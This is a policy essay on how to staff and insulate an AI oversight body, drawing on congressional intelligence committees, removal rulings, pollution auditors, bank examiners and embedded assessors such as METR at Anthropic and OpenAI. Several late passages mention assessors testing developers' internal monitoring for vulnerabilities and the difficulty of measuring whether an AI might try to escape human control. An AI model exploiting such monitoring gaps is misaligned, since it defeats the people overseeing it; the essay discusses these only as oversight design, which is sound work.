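Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the armed services committees were responsible for overseeing the CIA. Many people thought the subcommittees were too close to the agency to be objective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. After the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, Congress investigated. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created one in 1977.

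Senators could serve on the new committee for up to eight years and representatives for up to four two-year terms. The usual explanation is that Congress wanted to stop members from growing too friendly with the agencies, as their predecessors had. The political scientist Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, doubted this explanation because Congress never limited service on the armed services committees, where members presumably face the same temptation.

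Limits have an obvious cost when the subject is hard to learn. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took up half of a member's eight years. If T is the length of service and L is the time a member needs to learn the job, the share of service left for informed work is

(T − L) ÷ T

Graham's figures give (8 − 4) ÷ 8, or 50%. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended abolishing the limits so that members could build experience. The Senate abolished its limit that October. The House kept its limit but exempts the committee's chair and the senior member from the minority party.

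### How long members stayed

Zegart counted how many members of three committees in each chamber had served for at least five Congresses, or ten years, between 1975 and 2008:

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |
| Armed services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |

These gaps partly follow from the rule itself, since an eight-year limit stops almost everyone from reaching ten years. Zegart also found, more informatively, that most members of the House intelligence committee served for four years or less, half of what the rules allowed. Some had lost elections, or had only just joined when the data ended. But if many of the others left by choice, abolishing the limit would not have kept them.

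The Senate's change did let some members stay. Dianne Feinstein and Ron Wyden both joined the committee in 2001, so the old rule would have removed them by early 2009. Feinstein instead became chair that year and led a long investigation into the CIA's use of torture. In March 2013 Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

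Wyden's question was good because he already knew the answer, and a newcomer might not have known to ask it. But Feinstein, who had served just as long, defended the phone-records programme after the leak. Long service seems to have given both senators the knowledge to challenge the agencies without making them equally willing to do so.

### What the comparison can show

Comparing how oversight changed in the Senate and the House after 2004 can't isolate the effect of the Senate's rule change, because the same resolution also cut the Senate committee from 17 members to 15, gave the majority party a lead of only one seat, created an oversight subcommittee and funded a staff member for each senator on the committee. Congress also reorganised the intelligence agencies that year. And with only one committee in each chamber, a strong or weak chair can outweigh the effect of the rules.

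The Senate and House intelligence committees both investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Senate committee produced five volumes with support from both parties, while the House committee's Republicans and Democrats published rival accounts. Partisanship and personality explain the House quarrel better than inexperience does. Although tenure was longer on the Senate committee, the House committee's leaders, Devin Nunes and Adam Schiff, had each already served on it for about six years or more.

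Zegart's figures end in 2008, too soon to show much about the Senate without a limit. But the comparison shows that a legislature can drop its limit and keep some members much longer. Whether those members oversee the agencies better is still a matter of judgment.

### Why few legislators specialise in intelligence

Zegart argued that the limits survived because they suited the members. Voters care more about domestic policy than foreign policy, and they give secret agencies even less attention. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% dealt with foreign policy. A senator from Iowa who masters farm subsidies can count on organised farmers to supply information and reward the effort, but senators can't tell voters what their work on satellite surveillance involved.

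Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that nobody ever got a road or a bridge by sitting on the intelligence committee, and called serving on it "an act of patriotism". A term limit lets members move to a committee that is more useful to them without seeming to abandon a duty. Powerful legislators also seem to have lost interest in serving on the intelligence committees. The share of the Senate committee's members who were influential, by measures such as holding a leadership post or sitting on the committee that controls spending, fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007. The House figure fell from 47% to 25%.

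One committee staff member estimated that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified material. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. Zegart acknowledged that hearing counts miss phone calls, informal questions and bad ideas that officials drop because they expect trouble. The figures still fit her argument that few legislators have reason to put much time into the job.

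An AI committee might have almost the opposite problem. AI developers have money, lobbyists and many customers, so a legislator could raise a lot of money from them by specialising in AI. More members would then want to stay, including some whom a term limit should remove.

Longer service would not have fixed every problem Zegart found. The Senate intelligence committee voted twice to end a costly satellite programme, but the appropriations committees, which provide the money, overruled it. An AI board that could only advise would have a similar weakness, even if all its members had served for a decade.

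### Party leaders and borrowed expertise

In the House, the Speaker appoints the intelligence committee's members and the minority leader suggests those from the minority party. In the Senate, party leaders fill most of the seats, and eight of the original 15 had to go to members of four related committees. Leaders can therefore favour loyal or knowledgeable members, and can replace members.

In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had mentioned concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home, but Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision. Turner was exempt from the committee's term limit as chair, but the Speaker, who appoints the chair, could still remove him.

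By Zegart's count, only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency, so the intelligence committees depend on their staff. There is no official count of how many staff came from the agencies they oversee. Former intelligence officers are an obvious source, because few other candidates have both a security clearance and knowledge of the work. Staff also move to the agencies. George Tenet ran the Senate committee's staff until 1993, and by 1997 he was director of the CIA.

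A background in the agencies doesn't always make someone lenient. Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led the staff who investigated CIA torture. The CIA fought the investigation, and some of its employees improperly searched the investigators' computer files. The FBI and the CIA are rivals in some ways, so this is weaker evidence than if Jones had come from the CIA. An AI board with short terms would depend heavily on its staff, and many of the best-qualified applicants would come from the developers, so the conflict-of-interest rules for members would have to cover staff too.

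### Term limits in state legislatures

Twenty-one American states adopted term limits for their legislators in the early 1990s. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues used a survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that the limits made virtually no difference to the kinds of people who won office. Legislators under term limits paid less attention to the voters in their own districts and more to other concerns. Governors and state agencies gained influence over legislation, while committee chairs and majority leaders lost it.

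A committee chair with two years' experience may face an official who has run the same programme for 20 and can wait for the chair to leave. Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and Lyke Thompson interviewed Michigan legislators before and after the state's term limits took effect, and found that legislators afterwards gave less attention to monitoring state agencies and relied more on lobbyists for information. Research on lobbyists in other states is mixed. Term limits make new legislators more dependent on lobbyists, but also break up friendships that lobbyists spent years building, so lobbyists have to work harder to form new ones.

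Legislators also do less when they can't run again. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2022), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall studied about 780,000 bills and roughly 6,000 legislators in states with term limits. They compared how behaviour changed among legislators who had become ineligible for re-election and among those who could still run. Legislators in their last term sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes. There was little sign that their political positions changed.

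That last result is somewhat encouraging for an oversight board. Members who no longer need anyone's approval may work less hard, but they don't seem to become wildly unpredictable. The comparison is limited because voters, rather than a single appointer, had decided whether these legislators kept their jobs. A board can also require attendance and publish each member's record, rules that a legislature would find harder to impose on itself.

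### Length and renewal

A law on tenure has to settle how long a term lasts, whether a member can have another, whether members' terms end in different years, and whether a former member can ever return. People often lump these four questions together as "term limits".

The length of a term mainly affects how experienced members are. If a capable AI board member needs a year to learn the job, a two-year term leaves 50% of their service for informed work, a six-year term 83% and a 12-year term 92%. Beyond six years, the extra experience is worth less, and the danger that members will grow too close to the companies may be greater.

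A short renewable term can last as long as a long single one, but it gives the appointer a hold over the member. Suppose a law professor earns $70,000 a year more on the board than at a university, and hopes for a second five-year term. If voting against the appointer's wishes would cut the chance of reappointment from 80% to 50%, that vote has an expected cost of

0.30 × 5 × $70,000 = $105,000

An engineer who took a pay cut to join wouldn't lose income by leaving, but may want to keep the influence. Members can work out for themselves that keeping their seats may depend on pleasing the appointer, so the appointer doesn't have to threaten anyone.

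Appointers sometimes use this power openly. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, citing decisions it disliked. In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009), Joanna Shepherd examined almost all the decisions of American state supreme courts from 1995 to 1998. Judges who needed a governor or legislature to keep them in office were more likely to side with those branches in court. States choose judges differently for many reasons, so the reappointment rule may not explain the whole difference.

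A single long, non-renewable term removes the incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment. The European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010. The Chief Justice selects judges for the US surveillance court, who serve for up to seven years and can't be reappointed to it. But Anthropic's trustees face re-election by their colleagues every year, and the European Commission can decline to renew members of its AI panel after two years.

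Single terms have drawbacks. The appointer can't keep an excellent member or use the prospect of renewal to motivate a lazy one, and every member is in their last term, like those state legislators. Members appointed in mid-career will also need another job when the term ends, so a future employer may gain some of the influence the appointer has lost. This makes the paid cooling-off period described earlier more important for a board with single terms.

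A single term still seems better for a licensing board. Colleagues and the public can notice when a member misses meetings or writes thinly reasoned opinions, but they would find it much harder to tell that a well-argued vote was meant to secure reappointment.

### Staggering and the right to return

Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once, and ensure that some members always know the job. They work less well if members often leave early. Suppose that one president fills every vacancy on a nine-member board during four years in office, and that each member has a 10% chance a year of leaving before the term ends:

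| Length of term | Seats that come up on schedule in four years | Average seats filled, including early departures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 9.0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 7.0 |
| 9 years | 4 | 5.7 |
| 12 years | 3 | 5.1 |
| 18 years | 2 | 4.4 |

With a nine-year term, for example, four seats come up on schedule. Each of the other five has a 34% chance of falling vacant early, which adds 1.7 vacancies on average. The scheduled vacancies alone would leave the president one seat short of a majority, but with the early ones the president would usually get one. Very long terms would further reduce the number of scheduled vacancies, although more people would probably leave before completing them.

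Dividing the appointments is a more reliable protection than 18-year terms, because a president who fills only three of the nine seats can't appoint a majority even if terms last three years.

Staggered terms can also help someone who wants to shut a body down gradually. After blocking Chang, the United States went on to block every new appointment to the trade appeals body. Its members' terms ran out one by one, and in December 2019 it fell below the three members it needed to hear a new appeal. Letting members stay until a successor arrives would have prevented this, but it would also have let governments keep members they liked by delaying their replacement. Limiting such extensions to about six months would reduce that danger.

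A ban on consecutive terms, unlike a lifetime bar, lets members return after a break. The House intelligence committee's rule also allows this, since it limits members to four Congresses out of any six. A former AI board member who can return still has some reason to stay on good terms with the appointer. A lifetime bar removes that reason, but it also permanently excludes some experienced people.

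Lifetime bars can be too strict if the time allowed is short. California at first allowed six years in the lower chamber and eight in the upper. In 2012 voters replaced this with a total of 12 years, which legislators could spend in a single chamber, and Michigan's voters made a similar change ten years later. Both reforms gave legislators more time to learn one job, but they also cut the total from 14 years to 12, which may have been why many voters supported them.

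Even a lifetime bar on reappointment applies only to the same seat. Porter Goss, who had chaired the House intelligence committee for seven years, became director of the CIA in 2004 after President George W. Bush nominated him. An AI board's rules should stop the appointer from giving a member another desirable post for a year or two after the term. Otherwise, members who can't be reappointed could still try to please the appointer in the hope of a promotion.

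### The dismissals at the US privacy board

None of these rules protects a member whom the government can dismiss at will. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has five Senate-confirmed seats with staggered six-year terms. In January 2025 two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, were asked by email to resign and then were removed without any stated cause, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) notes that Trump himself had nominated both men in 2018.

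The chair was already leaving, so only one member remained, Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs at least three members for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that without a quorum the board couldn't open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved. PCLOB's news page, *Events and Press*, shows that Williams kept speaking and publishing as a board member in 2026. A board without a quorum can therefore look more active from outside than it is.

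LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district court ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over a dismissal at another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

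### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. By statute, the president could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to set this limit. Trump dismissed her anyway in March 2025, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

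On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the historical evidence was much more divided than the majority admitted, and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

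The same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The ruling was narrow. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history.

An American AI licensing board would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a company a licence is a clear example. A purely advisory AI panel might have a better case for protection from removal, because it doesn't regulate anyone. The privacy board's members could make the same argument, although their board's statute doesn't explicitly restrict removal.

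Their appeal still seemed undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board. A few days later, a panel of the same court was weighing removals from two little-known boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

Dismissals have continued. By 10 July, Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Its staff could carry on daily work, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards, according to *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Supreme Court also declined to hear a challenge by Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed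 member of the National Labor Relations Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*).

Strong protection from removal can also shield corrupt members. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor of the central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties over allegations of bribery. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban the next year because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence, and in 2023 a Latvian court convicted him. An AI board needs a way to remove a corrupt member quickly. Where the constitution allows it, a court could suspend the member on full pay while it examined the evidence, so that the government could start the process without controlling the result.

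### Terms for an AI board

Someone who joined a board in December 2020 for a six-year term would be leaving now. ChatGPT did not exist when they were appointed, so what they knew then about particular models would have been out of date for most of the term. This is a good reason not to choose members mainly for their knowledge of current systems. It is a weaker reason for very short terms, because knowing how companies present evidence, what they tend to omit and which questions have worked before stays useful for longer.

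A single term of about six years, with a lifetime bar on returning, would be a reasonable compromise. The board could give members several weeks a year to test current models alongside the staff. It could also hire technical specialists for two or three years at a time, under the same conflict rules as members but without a vote. (Moving inspectors between companies raises separate problems, which the next section covers.)

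If all the first members start together, some will need shorter terms to stagger later vacancies. Assigning the terms by lot would stop the appointer from giving allies the longest ones. The rules should not promise a second term to members who draw short terms, since that would give them the incentive that single terms are meant to remove.

In the United States, the board's powers need to be designed on the assumption that a president may dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a board had five members from the president's party and four from the other, requiring six votes to approve a licence would mean that at least one had to come from the minority. That works only if genuine members of the minority party hold the minority seats, and a president could dismiss them too.

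A quorum rule can help or hurt, depending on whether the law lets developers release a model that the board hasn't reviewed. If they may release it unless the board objects, a president who wants fewer restrictions can dismiss enough members to break the quorum, and every release will go ahead. If they need the board's approval, the same dismissals will stop all new releases, which gives the president and the industry a reason to keep the seats filled. But a president who wanted to punish the industry could then block its releases by leaving the board empty, and developers would press Congress to suspend the law.

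Congress could reduce that risk by letting existing licences continue and staff keep testing and inspecting when the board has no quorum. The privacy board's staff were able to continue approved projects without a quorum. New models would still have to wait for a working board, and the staff could publish how long each application had been waiting, so that voters could see the delay the empty seats were causing.

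## Rotating inspectors and assigning them at random

Board members may see a company's staff only at hearings, but an inspector can spend every working day in the company's offices. This teaches the inspector what to look for, but it also gives the company a long time to win the inspector over. If the company also chooses and pays its inspectors, strict ones lose business to lenient ones, and a whole profession can become lenient without anyone taking a bribe. An inspector who has stayed for years also can't report an old fault without admitting to having missed it the year before.

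Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories. They found that inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had inspected the factory before, and when the factory paid for the inspection. Leniency may not explain all of the difference, because some factories may have fixed their faults between visits, and those confident of passing may have been more willing to pay.

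Rotation limits how long an inspector works with the same company, and random assignment stops the company from choosing its inspector. An oversight body can use one without the other, but a lottery could still send the same inspector back year after year, and a company could still pick each inspector in a rotation.

Both measures make it less worthwhile to do favours. A false report pays a dishonest inspector if

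n × p × b > c

Here n is the number of inspections still to come, p is the chance that the same inspector carries out each one, b is what the company gives each time, and c is what the inspector risks by lying. If the company gives $5,000 each time and ten inspections remain, a permanent inspector can expect $50,000. If the overseer instead draws an inspector from a pool of ten for each inspection, each inspector can expect only $5,000. Instead of money, the company could offer a consulting contract or a recommendation to a future employer.

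### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on the subject took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose a private auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, about half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

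- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

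Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports, because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Better screening of auditors would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved, because the same auditor's honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

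The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The fund, the higher fee and the repeat measurements started at the same time as random assignment, and any of them could have caused most of the improvement. The bonus for accuracy came later, but its effect is also hard to separate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the checks were real. Testing every combination of the four initial changes would split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in 2015.

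An AI body that copied only the lottery might not get the results it wants, especially if it left out the repeat checks. If the engineers repeat one reading in five, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of an auditor's ten false readings. An AI inspector might write two major reports a year, and if one report in five were checked, a single false one would escape 80% of the time. The body would need to repeat perhaps half of such reports, at least in part.

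A lottery is a poor way to decide what to inspect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled official inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that visits to plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, because officials had some idea where the worst polluters were. An AI body should therefore choose who inspects a laboratory by lot, then let the inspectors follow their suspicions once inside.

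### Changing officials and alternating agencies

Klaus Abbink tested rotation on its own in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), after the German federal government had introduced it for its own staff. Students played either a company or an official. The company could send the official money, which the official could keep and still be free to grant or refuse a permit that helped the company but harmed other participants. In some sessions, pairs stayed together throughout the game. In others, Abbink matched people with a new partner every round.

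When partners changed every round, bribes fell by almost half and harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by about two-thirds. A company had less reason to pay someone it might not meet again, and an official who took the money and refused the permit had less to lose.

Rotation would probably have a weaker effect on real inspectors than it did in the game. Inspectors change every few years rather than every few minutes, and companies in a small industry can tell one another which inspectors are easy to please. The game also required no expertise, so changing partners had no downside.

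Many American banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. More banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider.

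Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State supervisors seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Replacing one state examiner with another would not have fixed either problem. An AI body could therefore have teams with different employers, such as a government institute and a nonprofit, assess successive models from the same developer. A persistent gap between the teams' assessments would give the body a reason to investigate, even if neither team was consistently right.

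### What auditors lose when they move

Auditors of company accounts have more experience of compulsory rotation than any other inspectors. Arthur Andersen had audited the energy company Enron for 16 years when Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. The United States responded by requiring the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years, although the firm may stay. The European Union makes large companies change audit firms, usually after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

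Rotating audit partners seems to help. China also requires it, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, had unusual access to the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows that someone else will soon review the files has good reason to fix any problems first.

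Changing the whole firm has greater drawbacks. Italy has required it since 1975, with three-year contracts that a company can renew twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that Italian auditors became more cautious in their last three years, when their contracts could no longer be renewed. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours in their first year, and that the quality of the accounts was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. Both studies inferred quality from patterns in the published accounts.

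Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) also found this problem among companies that had gone bankrupt in the United States. Auditors were more likely to have given no warning when they were new to the company. Most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, and a company in trouble may look for a lenient one, so inexperience may not be the only cause.

For an AI laboratory, this favours more frequent changes of the person who signs the report than of the organisation that employs the team. The rest of the team can then pass on what it knows to the new signatory.

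### Examiners who lived with one bank

Government examiners have worked in the offices of large American banks for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of the employee's arrival at a bank.

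The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to soften this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one case, supervisors privately thought a Goldman deal looked shady but raised it with the bank only gently. The New York Fed denied going easy on Goldman or dismissing her over her findings. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling that dispute.

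Supervisors have since tried to make examiners more independent of the banks they examine. The Federal Reserve moved authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee run from Washington, so the people closest to a bank no longer make the final decisions about it. The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rotate lead examiners, typically after about five years. (The section on conflicts of interest covers the limits on their later jobs.) It is hard to tell how much these changes have helped. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still thought the Comptroller's office could do more to guard against capture.

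Moving people can cause failures. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had seen the need to examine the trading unit but never examined it. A reorganisation in 2011 had moved many of the staff who knew about the unit to other work, and nobody had properly handed over their knowledge.

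### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic chose this model for its own assessors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compared the six staff of the nonprofit METR working in its offices to resident bank examiners. The six have company laptops and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would assess OpenAI from within.

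| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; Apollo Research generally asks clients for a market fee |
| Can the company stop a report? | No | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Can the company redact? | Yes | Yes, confidential information |

Neither company appears to have announced a rule requiring assessors to move on after a fixed time. No one outside the companies assigns the assessors, so the arrangement lacks both rotation and random assignment.

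METR's funding is closer to the Gujarat model. METR is funded mostly by donations, and it refuses money from AI companies and from donors acting for employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that this access is worth millions of dollars. The objection has some force, but METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably pay for some of the access itself.

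Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should receive fair pay. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but the plants in Gujarat could influence their auditors without tying fees to the result, because they could hire someone else the next year. Goodfire has a different kind of tie, since Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and would gain if OpenAI looked unsafe.

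The largest sums come from a company being evaluated. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so its position is something like Arthur Andersen's at Enron. A common fund, like the one suggested earlier for private certifiers, would be safer.

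Gyges's main complaint was that METR is not socially independent of Anthropic and has no power over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power, because Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But even bank examiners became deferential despite their legal power, so that power would not be enough to keep METR's staff independent.

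METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, that its relations with the companies had influenced its process, including how hard it contested redactions. METR deserves credit for this admission, which few inspectors would make. It suggests that the drift can begin before an inspector moves into a company's offices.

Anthropic's redactions have since become more important. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any information that was not already public.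 It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal, and the lack of redactions then does not mean the company has since become more secretive. As assessors see more, readers may have to take more of their conclusions on trust, and it matters more who chose the assessors.

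So far METR has been willing to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is encouraging, though the review came only three weeks after the embedded arrangement was announced.

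Repeat checks of AI systems will be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a probe in the same chimney. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. (She works at METR but was giving her own view.) If two teams disagree, one may be lenient, or they may have used different methods. For now, an oversight body could repeat the parts that have a clear answer, such as whether a monitoring system catches a known attack, and ask a second team to judge the rest without seeing the first team's conclusions.

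### Rotating when few people have the skills

METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, as Gyges noted, and some of them work on operations or policy. Assigning a team of six to each of five developers would take 30 assessors, almost as many people as METR employs. Money is a smaller obstacle than staffing. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years would pay for 400 people at $500,000 a year each, but there may not be 400 qualified people without close ties to a developer.

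A body with only six inspectors loses too much working time if it moves them often. Suppose each inspector needs six months to learn how a laboratory works. If all six move every year, they spend half their time learning, and the laboratory never has an inspector who already knows it when the new group arrives. If two move each year, each inspector stays for three years and spends 17% of that time learning, and four people who know the laboratory are always there to brief the newcomers.

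The body could still draw lots for the postings. With five laboratories, ten inspectors would change places each year, and nobody would know in advance who was going where. But the body would have to hold a separate draw for each speciality. If only three inspectors understand biological risks, a developer can get to know all three. Random assignment would do little to prevent that, and the body should put more effort into training people and borrowing specialists from government institutes or other countries.

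Developers will object that an inspector who moves from inspecting Anthropic to inspecting OpenAI takes Anthropic's secrets along. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping its rivals. A gap of a few months between postings would let some of the information go out of date, and inspectors could repeat other teams' tests in the meantime. Both companies have already accepted some of this risk by working with METR, whose staff spent three weeks in 2026 testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and later three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR reported finding new vulnerabilities each time.

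Short visits like these are probably the cheapest form of rotation. A permanent team could stay at each laboratory to keep its knowledge, while a visitor chosen at random from another organisation would arrive at short notice, examine whatever looked weakest and sign a separate report. The permanent team would then have the same reason to be careful as a Chinese audit partner in the last year of a posting.

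## A worked example: filling a nine-seat AI licensing board

Suppose a democracy has five large AI developers. Inspectors can describe what an AI system does, but a board of nine full-time members decides whether its developer may release it. A developer needs five votes for a licence. The constitution lets the legislature protect board members from dismissal.

No such board exists, so all the numbers about it here are assumptions. The United States may have come closest to having one, since *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. A month earlier, *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2026), had called for a commission of about five members that might issue licences.

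### Nine names from a pool of 492

The board advertises a salary of $250,000, with an extra $150,000 for scarce technical skills, and 600 people apply. That is 67 per seat, close to the UN scientific panel's 65 or so. Six hundred applicants may be optimistic for a full-time job with strict conditions. The EU's panel of up to 60 part-time experts attracted only "hundreds" (Zenner, 2025, *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*).

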